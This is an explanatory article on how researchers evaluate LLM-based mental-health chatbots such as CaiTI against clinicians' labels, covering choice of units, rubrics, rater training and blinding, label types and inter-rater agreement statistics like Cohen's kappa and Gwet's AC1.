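# Evaluating LLM-based mental-health chatbots against clinician labels: majority votes, accuracy measures and real users

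## What the chatbot produces and what clinicians are asked to judge

A mental-health chatbot is a program that talks with people about their mood, worries and daily habits, and sometimes leads them through exercises from psychotherapy. Many recent ones run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a vast body of text to generate replies to what a user writes. To find out how well such a chatbot works, researchers often ask clinicians to read its output and say what it should have produced, then count how often the output matches the clinicians' answers.

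Older chatbots were easier to check than LLM-based ones. *Contextualizing Clinical Benchmarks*, by Flathers, Dwyer and colleagues, compares three designs. A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree, so a tester can check every path. A later design uses machine learning to interpret free typing but still picks its reply from a fixed list, which a clinician can approve before launch. An LLM composes a new reply each time, depending on the wording of the message, the conversation so far and chance, so a clinician cannot approve every reply in advance. The US National Eating Disorders Association's chatbot, Tessa, began as a rule-based program. After an upgrade added generative AI, allegedly without the researchers' knowledge, Tessa gave users diet content.

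### General assistants and purpose-built systems

People who seek emotional support from an LLM mostly do not need a special product. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. The share is about twice as high among adults under 30, according to the centre's companion chart, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Among young people who seek this kind of help, 69% use all-purpose programs such as ChatGPT or Claude, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health* (2026). *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll of 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, 88% of whom raised concerns about the lack of clinical oversight.

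A purpose-built system has a stated clinical use. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, described a hypothetical example for a November 2025 meeting of outside advisers. It was an LLM therapy program that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression who are not in therapy. By then the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but none used generative AI for a mental-health condition.

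When a program has a defined task at each step, a clinician can judge whether the output did that task. A general assistant has no such script, so the clinician has to rely on broader ideas of what a responsible reply looks like. Labels collected for one product also don't carry over safely to another that runs on the same model. Flathers and colleagues point out that one base model can behave very differently depending on the instructions, filters and extra training that a developer adds.

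### Decisions and free text

What a chatbot produces comes in two kinds, and clinicians judge them differently.

Some outputs are decisions, such as whether a user's message answers the question the chatbot asked, which type of distorted thinking it contains, or whether the person is at risk. The program chooses from a short list of possible answers, often just yes or no, and a clinician can choose from the same list. If the two choices differ, evaluators count the program as wrong. The clinician can also write the answer key before any program has run, and researchers can reuse it for every model they test.

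The rest is free text, such as guidance through an exercise or a few sentences of sympathy. No answer key is possible for free text, because a message from a distressed user has many good replies, which may not share a single phrase. A clinician has to read each reply and judge whether it is acceptable in context. This takes a lot of clinician time, because labelling can start only after the model has written its replies, and a new model's replies need new labels.

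In a working chatbot, a decision often determines which text the user sees. If the chatbot wrongly classifies a sensible answer as off-topic, it will respond with a polite, well-worded, but unnecessary correction.

### Why clinicians' labels stand in for truth

Mental health care has very few objective checks like the laboratory measurement that the maker of a new blood-sugar meter can compare its readings with. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, explain that language is the medium of care and a central source of clinical information. Diagnosis, risk assessment and monitoring depend on what patients say, and some symptoms, such as disorganised speech in psychosis, are ways of talking.

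In the 29 studies of screening and diagnosis that Leung and colleagues reviewed, the answers treated as correct came from sources such as symptom questionnaires, psychiatrists' diagnoses and physician-checked annotations, all of which depend on someone's report or judgement. Even forecasts depend on them. One study used an LLM's ratings of short written responses to predict increases in depression severity, which researchers normally measure with a symptom scale.

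There isn't even a questionnaire for a single chatbot reply. Researchers could track whether users get better, which is worth knowing, but recovery takes weeks and depends on much besides the chatbot. Nor would it show which of several hundred replies was the bad one. Researchers could also use medical exam questions, but Flathers and colleagues doubt that these are enough, partly because psychiatry typically makes up only 5–15% of the questions in the standard sets and partly because the questions may leak into models' training data. They add that high exam scores don't predict performance in open-ended clinical scenarios, where communication matters as much as recall.

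So evaluators ask clinicians and treat their answer as correct. A label used this way is usually called *ground truth*. The name is slightly misleading, because the label records what certain clinicians thought when they read a certain text, and other clinicians might have judged it differently.

Clinicians can label either a *benchmark dataset*, which is a fixed set of prompts, replies or simulated conversations prepared for testing, or *deployment data*, which are a chatbot's conversations with its real users. Prepared material is far more common in this field. Of the 66 studies in the review by Leung and colleagues, 37 used vignettes (short constructed cases) or simulations, and 22 used existing records such as interview transcripts and clinical notes. Only seven involved live use of a model or data collected as events unfolded, and some of those took place in controlled research settings.

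### The running example: CaiTI

*LLM-based Conversational AI Therapist for Daily Functioning Screening and Psychotherapeutic Intervention* (Nie, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes CaiTI, a chatbot that a team based mainly at Columbia University designed with four licensed psychotherapists. CaiTI shows the whole procedure unusually well because therapists labelled both its prepared test data and its conversations with users. It runs on phones, computers and Amazon's smart speakers. The team intended it as a precaution, to check how someone is coping day to day and offer some support, not as a replacement for diagnosis or treatment.

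A session begins with questions about everyday functioning. CaiTI covers 37 areas, which the paper calls dimensions, including sleep, mood, work, alcohol, family relationships and self-harm. The therapists supplied 7 to 11 sample questions for each, and an LLM varies the wording. Users can answer however they like.

The Response Analyzer then splits the answer into sentences and assigns each one a dimension and a score. A score of 0 means the user is doing well in that dimension, 1 means there are some problems but no immediate need to act, and 2 means the matter needs closer attention from a health-care provider. The 37 dimensions and three scores give 111 possible classes, and there are five more for general responses such as "yes", "maybe" or "stop". The score for a bare "yes" depends on the question. It is 0 in reply to "Are you showing up for work or school?" and 2 in reply to "Do you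 often drink alone?" A single answer can also cover several dimensions. If a user says they never drink alone but enjoy drinking with friends, the Analyzer should record a 0 for alcohol and another 0 for friendships.

After a score of 2, CaiTI repeats the user's statement back and asks for more detail. This technique comes from motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change. A module called a Reasoner then classifies the reply as valid if it relates to the question or to what the user said before, and as invalid otherwise. If the reply is invalid, a Guide writes a message to help the user give a more relevant one. Once the reply is valid, the Validator writes a short message of empathy and encouragement. "Validation" here is the therapist's term for acknowledging a person's feelings, not a check on the reply.

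The session ends with an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and rework unhelpful thoughts. The user picks one problem area, then recognises a negative thought, challenges it and reframes it. Each of these three stages has its own Reasoner and Guide, and after repeated invalid replies CaiTI stops the exercise and recommends professional help. At the first stage the user is supposed to state the distorted thought, so "I'll never get anything right" could be a valid reply, and the therapists wanted the Reasoner to accept such replies.

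| Module | Output | Kind | Test material from the therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response Analyzer | A dimension and a score for each sentence | Decision | 6,950 labelled replies and 300 general responses, with 10% held back for testing |
| Follow-up Reasoner | Valid or invalid | Decision | 593 follow-up replies, 244 of them invalid |
| CBT Reasoners | Valid or invalid at each of three stages | Decision | 146 situations with a reply for every stage, 65 replies invalid in all |
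| Guides | Help towards a valid reply | Free text | The invalid replies from the two sets above |
| Validator | Empathic support | Free text | The 593 follow-up replies |

No suitable dataset existed for the Response Analyzer, so the therapists created one. They also drew on their experience with clients to prepare the material for the other modules. The models' decisions could be checked against the therapists' labels, but the therapists had to read the free text each model wrote. Nie and colleagues compared four models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2), so the therapists had 2,372 empathic messages to label for the 593 follow-up replies alone.

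The version of CaiTI that people used ran on GPT models, and Llama 2 was used only in the comparison. All of these models are now several generations old, so CaiTI's scores don't show what current LLMs can do. The method the team used to obtain those scores is still in use.

The user study had 20 volunteers, ten men and ten women aged 18 to 40. All were students or employed, and none reported a history of serious mental or physical illness. They used CaiTI for 14 days, with laboratory sessions on the first and last day and conversations at home in between, ideally daily and at least twice a week. Four of them carried on for 24 weeks, had regular sessions with a licensed therapist and filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety every two weeks. The team pooled the logs of all 454 sessions from both periods, and four therapists individually labelled the outputs of the Reasoners,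 Guides and Validator.

The volunteers were young and fairly well, so the logs offer little evidence about people in crisis. The therapists who set the standard had also helped design the conversations and write the models' instructions. Involving them was a sensible way to build a chatbot, but it means the scores measure agreement with the project's own therapists. Clinicians with no stake in CaiTI might have judged it more harshly.

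### The state of evaluation practice

CaiTI's therapists labelled more material, and more kinds of it, than seems usual. *Large Language Model–Based Chatbots and Agentic AI for Mental Health Counseling* (Cho et al., 2026) is the best guide to common practice. It systematically reviews 20 studies published up to May 2025, not including CaiTI.

Eighteen of the 20 studies reported quantitative measures, and eleven of those used word-based scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. Both compare a chatbot's reply with a reference reply that a person has written or chosen. BLEU counts how many of the reply's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the reply. Much of their appeal is that computers can calculate them instantly. But if the reference is "You should not blame yourself", every word of the reply "You should blame yourself"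 appears in it, while no word of "It wasn't your fault" does. Cho and colleagues conclude that such scores give limited insight into whether a reply is appropriate or therapeutic. Six studies measured fluency and coherence, which have a similar weakness because a harmful sentence can be fluent.

Human judgement was just as common, with eighteen studies reporting some form of it. The raters were usually mental-health professionals, trained researchers or other experts, who judged qualities such as relevance and empathy. For seven of the eighteen studies, the review lists neither the number of raters nor the number of samples they rated. The expert panels whose size it does list mostly had two to eight people.

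None of the 20 studies reported a registered randomised trial or an independent clinical validation in real care. This finding applies only to the studies that met the review's criteria, not to the whole field. *Frameworks, Methodologies, and Tools for Evaluating Large Language Models*, a 2026 protocol for a further review, cites a randomised trial of the purpose-built chatbot Therabot, which reported significant reductions in depressive and anxiety symptoms in a clinical population. Such a trial can show that people who used a chatbot improved more than people who did not, without showing whether a competent therapist would have been willing to send a particular message to a particular user, which is what clinicians judge when they label replies.

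## How clinicians label chatbot outputs

Evaluators first decide how much text each label will cover. They then write instructions, recruit and train clinicians as raters, hide information that might sway them, and collect each rater's labels separately. Poor choices at any of these steps lead to errors in the ground truth that are hard to spot.

### Choosing the unit

CaiTI's evaluators mostly labeled small units, such as one sentence from the user or one message from the chatbot. Small units produce many labels from few conversations, and they make it easy to find the text that received a bad label.

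Labels given to one message at a time can miss faults that build up over a conversation. Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave licensed therapists and chatbots the same two scripted scenarios, in which a fictional user describes a problem over five or six messages. The May 2024 versions of the chatbots made 7.4 suggestions on average, and the therapists made 3.0. The therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times on average, and the chatbots 3.4 times. A clinician reading the chatbots' suggestions one at a time might have approved most of them and missed that the chatbots made too many suggestions and asked too little first.

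Omissions are even harder to see in single messages, because a missing explanation leaves no bad message to flag. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) therefore had clinicians read whole sessions. Behavioural activation is a treatment for depression in which people plan activities likely to lift their mood. The 48 sessions were conversations between a GPT-4o chatbot and LLMs instructed to play young patients. Clinicians scored 14 components of the treatment from 0 to 6. Mood assessment averaged 5.42, but the explanation of positive reinforcement (why a reward makes an activity easier to repeat) averaged 2.92.

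Whole sessions are slow to read, and each of the ten clinicians managed three to six in one to two hours. A low score for a session also doesn't show which message caused it, so Kuhlmeier and colleagues added open questions about what the chatbot should have done better. A common-sense compromise is to label one message at a time but show the rater everything before it.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a written guide to what each label means and how to choose between labels. The definitions are usually easy to write, and most of the work is in settling borderline questions, such as whether "I don't know" answers a question or whether a kind reply with one careless sentence is acceptable. If the rubric doesn't settle these, each rater will decide them in their own way.

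The form of the answer matters too. *CARE-MH* (2026), a project to make mental-health evaluations comparable, reproduces a rubric from the benchmark CounselBench that mixes several forms. Raters score overall quality, empathy, specificity and toxicity from 1 to 5. For factual consistency, they choose a score from 1 to 4 or "I am not sure", and for the question about medical advice, they choose yes, no or "I am not sure". An unsure option spares raters from guessing, but evaluators should decide before they see the results whether to treat an unsure answer as a failure, a missing label or a reason to ask someone else.

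Abstract qualities take more work to label. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) examined whether chatbots take over thinking that users should do for themselves. They define "cognitive atrophy" as a pattern in which repeated replies shift coping, interpretation, decisions or the handling of emotions from the user to the LLM. Raters could not reliably score this from a definition alone, so three experts broke it into 20 attributes. Five describe the user's message, ten describe the reply (such as whether it gives directive advice or changes the topic), and five are yes-or-no risk flags. Reviewers also highlighted the words in a reply that supported their scores, so another person can check a disputed label against them.

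A rubric like this reflects a view of good therapy. The experts drew partly on motivational interviewing, so a reply that solves the user's problem counts towards the risk of atrophy. That is reasonable when someone is deciding whether to leave a partner, but less so when someone asks how to book an appointment with a psychiatrist. Even raters who apply such a rubric perfectly can produce labels that therapists from another school would dispute.

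### Recruiting and training raters

"Clinician" covers a wide range of people in this literature. CaiTI's raters were all licensed, but Kuhlmeier and colleagues recruited two licensed raters and eight advanced trainees. Scholich and colleagues used licensed therapists to review the chatbots' conversations, but the two people who coded every message for therapeutic techniques were a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology and a researcher with no clinical background. Spotting a technique may need less experience than judging whether it was wise to use it, so a mixed team can make sense.

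Experienced raters can still apply the same rubric differently, so training usually includes *calibration*, in which raters label the same small set of texts, compare their answers, discuss the differences and try again. The clinicians who rated transcripts for *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for high-risk mental-health conversations, went through rubric training and calibration. The two coders in the study by Scholich and colleagues trained with a licensed clinical psychologist, then compared their independent codes and settled differences until their agreement was high. They then coded the remaining messages independently and met when a code was uncertain.

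Badawi and colleagues measured how calibration affected reviewers' agreement with experts. Seven reviewers, all enrolled in accredited graduate programmes, coded replies from five LLMs to ten conversation turns. The three experts who had written the rubric coded the same replies, and the team checked the reviewers' answers against this *gold standard*. The reviewers then attended a workshop on their disagreements and coded again. Six reviewers' agreement with the experts rose by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh reviewer's agreement fell and was the lowest overall, at 69.5%, so the team dropped that person.

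The six who remained matched the experts 78.8% of the time on average. Even after training, they disagreed with the experts on about one item in five, under a fairly generous rule that counted certain neighbouring scores as a match on six of the 20 attributes. The improvement may also overstate the effect of the training. If the second round reused items discussed in the workshop, some of the gain could come from remembering the agreed answers. Dropping the seventh reviewer was sensible if that person had misunderstood the rubric, but it also removed a dissenting opinion, and the agreement figures don't show whether a clinician was careless or interpreted the replies differently.

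This work took 218 hours, including calibrating the experts, writing the manual, training the reviewers and completing the main round of labelling. Human evaluation cost more than any other part of the project, including the roughly 125,000 calls to the language models. Much of the human work has to be done before there are any usable labels, which helps explain why small projects skip it.

### Blinding and independent labels

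Raters who know which company's model wrote a reply may let their opinion of the company affect their ratings, so evaluators remove the models' names. They can also shuffle the replies so that no model always comes first. Scholich and colleagues hid the three chatbots' names from the therapists who reviewed and ranked the chatbots' conversations.

Style can reveal who wrote a reply even when names are hidden. In the same study, the chatbots wrote 1,415 words on average across the scenarios and the therapists wrote 393, so anyone comparing the two would soon guess which was which. Evaluators could trim all replies to a similar length, but then clinicians would be judging text that no user would receive. It is often more honest to leave the replies unedited and accept that the blinding is partial.

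Hiding that the patients are artificial is also worthwhile, because clinicians who knew might be more forgiving of an awkward exchange or less interested in it. Kuhlmeier and colleagues told their clinicians that the sessions involved a chatbot, but revealed only after the ratings that the patients were artificial too. Some may have suspected anyway, since the clinicians rated the artificial users' authenticity at 2.75 on a scale from 0 to 6.

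Evaluators can also check the raters by hiding test items among the conversations they review. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected 610 mental-health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written scoring rubrics. An LLM first picked out conversations that seemed relevant to mental health, and clinicians then checked the selection in two blinded rounds. The team included some conversations it already knew did not belong, which would reveal a clinician who was approving everything.

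Finally, raters should label alone before they talk to each other. If four therapists label together, three may defer to the most senior one, and the evaluators record one opinion four times. Kuhlmeier and colleagues had independent ratings, but only one clinician rated each session in the main analysis. They point out that they could not separate differences between sessions from differences between raters. A low score might reflect a poor session or a strict clinician.

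### Validity labels

A *validity label* is a clinician's yes-or-no judgment of whether a user's reply meets the purpose of the current step. The evaluators then score the chatbot on whether it reached the same decision.

Suppose a user has told a chatbot that they sleep badly, and the chatbot asks what the hour before bed is usually like. The user answers, "My manager moved the deadline again." To label this, a clinician would:

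1. Identify the purpose of the step, which here is to learn more about the sleep problem.
2. Read back through the conversation. If the user said earlier that work worries keep them awake, the deadline is part of the answer. If work has not come up, the reply looks like a change of subject.
3. Record the label. CaiTI's therapists used 0 for valid and 1 for invalid.
4. Leave the comparison to the evaluators, who check whether the program also chose 0 or 1.

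If the clinician finds the earlier remark about work and records 0, a program that output 1 is wrong and will send the user a needless correction. In the opposite error, the program accepts an irrelevant reply and moves on without the information it needed.

The label records whether the user's reply fits the current step of the exercise, not whether the reply is true, sensible or healthy. For example, "My friends only invite me because they feel sorry for me" is a valid reply in the step of CaiTI's exercise where the user gives a negative thought. Two steps later, when the user is supposed to reframe that thought, the same sentence is invalid because it only repeats it. Raters therefore need to see which step they are judging. In the 146 practice situations that CaiTI's therapists wrote, 15 replies were invalid when the task was to recognise a negative thought and 33 when it was to reframe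 one.

"Validity" has another meaning in the theory of testing, where a test has validity if it measures what it claims to measure. A team could label every user reply correctly as valid or invalid and still have a test of low validity, for instance because the replies were much tidier than anything real users write. The cognitive atrophy project also raises a question of validity in the testing sense. Badawi and colleagues measured patterns in the chatbots' replies, and they are clear that they did not measure any change in users' thinking. Better labelling cannot show whether a high score predicts such a change.

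### Appropriateness labels

An *appropriateness label* is a clinician's judgement of whether a chatbot's free-text reply is clinically acceptable in its context.

A user might write, "I didn't get the job. I told my dad and he just laughed." A chatbot meant to offer empathy might reply, "That must have hurt, especially coming from your dad. He has never believed in you. Do you want to tell me more about what happened?" A clinician might first check that the reply offers empathy, which it does, and then look for anything dangerous and find nothing obvious. But "He has never believed in you" is a problem because the user never said that their father had always doubted them, and a person who is already upset may well accept the idea.

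What the clinician records depends on the format.

| Format | A possible record for this reply | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Inappropriate | How serious the fault is |
| Scale from 1 to 5 | 3 | Which sentence lost the points |
| Weighted criteria | 4 points out of 8 | Any fault that no criterion covers |

Yes-or-no labels are quick to give and easy to combine across raters, but they don't show how serious a problem is. CaiTI's therapists judged 69 of the Validator's 2,013 messages to real users inappropriate, though Nie and colleagues describe these as only slightly inappropriate. In 30 of them, the model had added its own interpretation of what the user said, as in the sentence about the father. Another 24 followed user replies of fewer than three words, which gave the model very little information. A yes-or-no label would have counted each of these the same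 as a message that encouraged self-harm. The team learned what to fix from the therapists' comments rather than the labels.

#### Graded scales

Graded scales keep some of the information about seriousness. One comes from suicide-prevention training, in which clinicians practise responding to people at risk. People at risk also use chatbots. Bentley et al. (2026) cite an OpenAI estimate that roughly 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users indicate a suicide plan or intent in their conversations.

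The revised Suicidal Ideation Response Inventory, or SIRI-2, has 24 remarks by hypothetical patients, each followed by two possible replies from a clinician. For example, one reply to a patient who doubts that anyone cares whether they live or die is "It sounds like you're feeling pretty isolated." Test-takers rate all 48 replies from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). A panel of suicide experts rated the same replies, and a test-taker's score is the sum of the distances between their ratings and the experts' average ratings, so lower is better. The best possible score is 12.90 rather than 0, presumably because test-takers give whole numbers and the experts' averages are often fractions.

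McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025), in *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, gave this test to three LLMs in mid-2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 36.7, ChatGPT-4o 45.7 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.5. In an earlier study, counsellors with master's degrees had scored 54.7 before training in suicide intervention and 41.0 after it. The LLM results are out of date, since all three models have had several successors, but they still illustrate what a graded scale can reveal.

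All three models were more lenient than the experts, rating replies higher by an average of 0.86 points for ChatGPT-4o, 0.73 for Gemini and 0.61 for Claude. Yet they ranked the replies in much the same order as the experts, with correlations of 0.93 for ChatGPT-4o, 0.96 for Claude and 0.81 for Gemini. Adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change a correlation, so a rater who is consistently too generous can still have a very high one. ChatGPT-4o's score of 45.7 is about 0.95 points of distance per reply, so most of its disagreement with the experts was leniency. If evaluators had recorded only "appropriate" or "inappropriate", they would have seen some replies change category but not that ratings were higher across nearly the whole scale.

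The models rated replies that other people had written, which McBain and colleagues note is a different skill from answering a suicidal person well. The expert standard is also limited, because McBain and colleagues did not know how many years of clinical practice the panel members had. The experts all gave the same rating to only one of the 48 replies.

#### Criteria written for each conversation

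Clinicians can also write a short list of criteria for each conversation before any chatbot replies to it. For the user who didn't get the job, they might award 5 points if the reply acknowledges the hurt, award 3 if it invites the user to say more, and subtract 4 if it claims something about the father that the user never said. The reply above would earn 5 + 3 − 4 = 4 points out of a possible 8, or 50%.

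This is about the closest thing to a reusable answer key for free-text replies. The weights are themselves clinical judgements. Cutting the penalty from 4 points to 1 would raise the same reply's score to 88%.

A large recent example is MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and developed with help from more than 80 licensed mental-health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). OpenAI argues that most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies and measured success with broad criteria fixed in advance. As a result, it says, there was little evidence on how models handle the wider range of conversations people have, such as those about everyday stress, a difficult relationship or supporting someone else.

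DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief, reports that the benchmark has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages. They range from non-urgent situations to emergencies, and the users include teenagers, adults and carers. The experts came from 22 countries, and there are 5,262 weighted criteria, a little over four per conversation. Synthetic conversations avoid exposing anyone's private messages but are somewhat less realistic.

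Four or so criteria can capture what matters most in a conversation, but a reply could meet them all and still contain a harmful sentence that nobody foresaw. A clinician reading the whole reply might catch it. The benchmark's independence is also open to question, because OpenAI makes one of the chatbots that people will use it to compare. OpenAI has released the benchmark openly, so outside clinicians can at least examine the criteria and object to them.

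### Classification labels

A *classification label* is the category or score a clinician assigns to a piece of text. It can describe the user's words, as in CaiTI's screening questions, or the chatbot's, as when Scholich and colleagues coded the techniques used in each message.

The simplest labelling scheme allows only one label per text. Suppose the task is to name the type of distorted thinking in "She hasn't texted back, so the friendship is over." A clinician would first separate the fact (no text yet) from the conclusion (the friendship is over), then compare the inference with the definitions in the rubric. It fits both "jumping to conclusions", because the evidence is thin, and "catastrophising", because the user has assumed the worst outcome. Two good clinicians could therefore choose different labels, and the evaluators would record a disagreement even though the clinicians might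 not think they disagree.

Allowing several labels solves that problem but makes scoring harder. If the clinician records both distortions and the program finds only catastrophising, the evaluators can mark the answer wrong because the sets don't match, or they can give partial credit. The same program can look much better under the second rule, so evaluators have to state which one they used. Test material can also make the task look easier than it is. CaiTI's scheme allowed several labels per reply, but the therapists' 6,950 sample replies had only 7,000 labels in total, so at most 50 replies, fewer than one in a hundred, could have had more than one.

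Some categories have an order. Imagine a rubric with four levels of suicide risk: no sign of risk, a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, and a plan or intent. A user writes, "Some mornings I wish I just wouldn't wake up." The second level fits these words, because the user expresses a wish to be dead but no thought of acting on it. A clinician would then check the rest of the conversation for signs of a higher level, such as a reference to a method or a date. If the user had written nothing more, the rubric would need a rule for handling the remaining uncertainty. Many clinicians would want the chatbot to ask a direct question before anyone settled on a level.

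With ordered levels, the size of a mistake matters. Labeling this message "active thoughts" is one level too high and may lead the program to ask an unnecessary question. Labeling a stated plan "no sign of risk" is three levels too low, and the person may get no help. Plain accuracy counts each as one error. Mistakes also differ in their consequences in CaiTI, where confusing a 0 with a 1 only changes the record, but mistaking a 2 for a 1 means that the chatbot never asks about the problem.

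### What biases the labels

Seeing the model's answer first can bias a rater towards it. A therapist who reads "Decision: valid" beside a doubtful reply may agree because of it, which would inflate the program's measured accuracy. CaiTI's stored logs contained the Reasoners' decisions alongside the conversations. Deleting those decisions would not have been enough to hide them, because CaiTI's next message reveals them. If it helps the user improve the reply, the Reasoner must have classified that reply as invalid. Evaluators can avoid this by cutting the conversation off just after the user's reply and showing the rest later.

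Raters have to see the model's answer to judge free text, but they can think about the case first. Scholich and colleagues had therapists write their own replies to both scenarios, which took about 20 minutes, before reading the chatbots' replies. This gives each therapist an independent point of comparison, though it may also make them less patient with good replies that take a different approach.

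Helping to design the system is a subtler influence on clinicians' labels. CaiTI's therapists supplied examples of good messages for the models' instructions and later judged the messages that the models wrote in imitation of them. Messages like their own examples would naturally look right to them. If the examples shared a weakness, such as too much reassurance, they were the people least likely to notice it. However, they knew exactly what each step was for without having to learn it from a rubric. By contrast, none of the clinicians who rated sessions for Kuhlmeier and colleagues had worked on the chatbot, and Badawi and colleagues separated the experts who wrote the rubric from the reviewers who applied it. A project with a small budget could do something similar by asking one or two outside clinicians to relabel a sample.

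Labelling many outputs can tire clinicians and affect their judgements. In CaiTI's user study, the Reasoners, Guides and Validator produced about 5,800 outputs for the therapists to label. At 30 seconds each, this would take each therapist more than 48 hours, and most of the outputs were fine. After a few hundred acceptable messages in a row, people start to skim and approve the next one because that is easiest, which favours the chatbot. Short sessions help, as does a random order, so that the same messages don't always come last. Kuhlmeier and colleagues allowed breaks within and between sessions. Repeating a few items without warning would show whether a rater still gives the same answers at the end of the day.

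Raters also often know less about the user than a therapist would. "I'm fine, I've sorted everything out" is good news from most people, but it might be a reason to call someone who described a suicide plan the week before. A clinician who sees only the later session can't tell which case applies and will probably label a cheerful reply from the chatbot as appropriate. A therapist in the room can also hear a flat voice or notice a long pause. CaiTI analysed only the text of what users said, even when they spoke to a smart speaker. Nie and colleagues did this to protect privacy, but acknowledged that the sound of speech carries information.

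## How far clinicians agree with one another

When two clinicians label the same output differently, a chatbot can match only one of them. *Inter-rater agreement* is how often raters give the same label, and it indicates how informative a score based on their labels can be. It doesn't show that the labels are right, because clinicians can make the same mistake.

### The statistics

*Raw agreement* is the share of outputs to which two raters give the same label. With three or more raters, evaluators usually calculate it for every pair and average the results. Raw agreement works for any set of categories, but it can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. If two clinicians each approve 97% of a chatbot's messages, they will agree on about 94% of them even if each chooses which messages to reject at random.

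Other statistics therefore correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *Cohen's kappa* does this for two raters:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. To estimate chance agreement, evaluators multiply the share of outputs that one rater put in each category by the share that the other rater put in it, then add up the products. Kappa suits unordered categories, such as valid and invalid. *Fleiss' kappa*, which is used for three or more raters, averages the observed agreement over pairs of raters and estimates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels.

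For ordered labels, evaluators can use a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. *MATRI* (2026), which describes a chatbot for questions about maternal health, reports weighted kappas for three medical experts who scored the chatbot's answers from 1 to 3. Their agreement was 0.45 on correctness but only 0.14 on the quality of communication.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

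alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is how much different raters' labels for the same output differ, and expected disagreement is how much labels drawn at random from all the labels would differ. Alpha works with any number of raters, even if some skipped some outputs. Evaluators choose how to count a mismatch, so alpha can be used for unordered categories, where every mismatch counts the same, or ordered ones, where a 1 against a 5 counts more than a 4 against a 5.

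The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, suits numerical ratings such as scores from 1 to 5. It estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the outputs, as opposed to differences between raters and random error. One version describes a single rater's scores, and another describes the average of several raters' scores. If the single-rater figure is r and there are k raters, the two are linked like this:

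ICC of the average = (k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A single-rater ICC of 0.30 becomes 0.56 for the average of three raters, because averaging cancels out some of their differences. The raters themselves don't agree any more closely. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret when a paper doesn't say whether it applies to a single rater or to an average.

*Gwet's AC1* uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance. If p is the average share of outputs that the raters put in a category, and there are q categories:

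chance agreement = the sum of p × (1 − p) over all categories, ÷ (q − 1)

For yes-or-no labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of "yes" labels. This estimate is highest, at 0.5, when the labels split evenly, and it approaches 0 when almost all the labels are the same. AC1 assumes that raters guess only on hard cases, so nearly identical labels suggest that they did little guessing. Evaluators mostly use AC1 for categorical labels when one category is rare.

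### When bad replies are rare

Most of a working chatbot's messages are acceptable, as CaiTI's therapists found. Suppose two clinicians label 100 messages from a similar chatbot:

| | Clinician B: safe | Clinician B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician A: safe** | 94 | 2 |
| **Clinician A: unsafe** | 3 | 1 |

They agree on 95 messages, so raw agreement is 95%.

A called 96 messages safe and 4 unsafe, and B called 97 safe and 3 unsafe. The agreement expected by chance is 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.932. Observed agreement is 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.932) ÷ (1 − 0.932), or about 0.26.

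The average share of messages called unsafe is 3.5%, so chance agreement under AC1 is 2 × 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.068. AC1 is then (0.95 − 0.068) ÷ (1 − 0.068), or about 0.95.

Agreement on the same labels looks poor by kappa and nearly perfect by AC1 only because chance agreement is 93% under kappa and 7% under AC1. If unsafe messages were as common as safe ones, the two statistics would give similar values. For example, if the clinicians had agreed on 48 safe and 47 unsafe messages and still disagreed on five, both would be 0.90. CaiTI's prepared follow-up replies were closer to an even split, since 41% of them were invalid.

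Kappa is low in the example because the clinicians barely agree about which messages are unsafe. Of the six messages that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only one. That disagreement matters a great deal in a safety test, and neither the raw figure nor AC1 shows it. But kappa depends on very few cases here. If each clinician had flagged one of the messages that only the other had flagged, kappa would have risen to 0.65.

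A worse weakness of AC1 is that it can rise when a rater stops reading the messages. Suppose B approves all 100 without reading them, while A still flags four. Raw agreement goes up to 96% and AC1 to 0.96, but kappa falls to 0. Evaluators can avoid these problems by printing the table of counts, which shows readers how many bad replies there were and how often the raters found the same ones.

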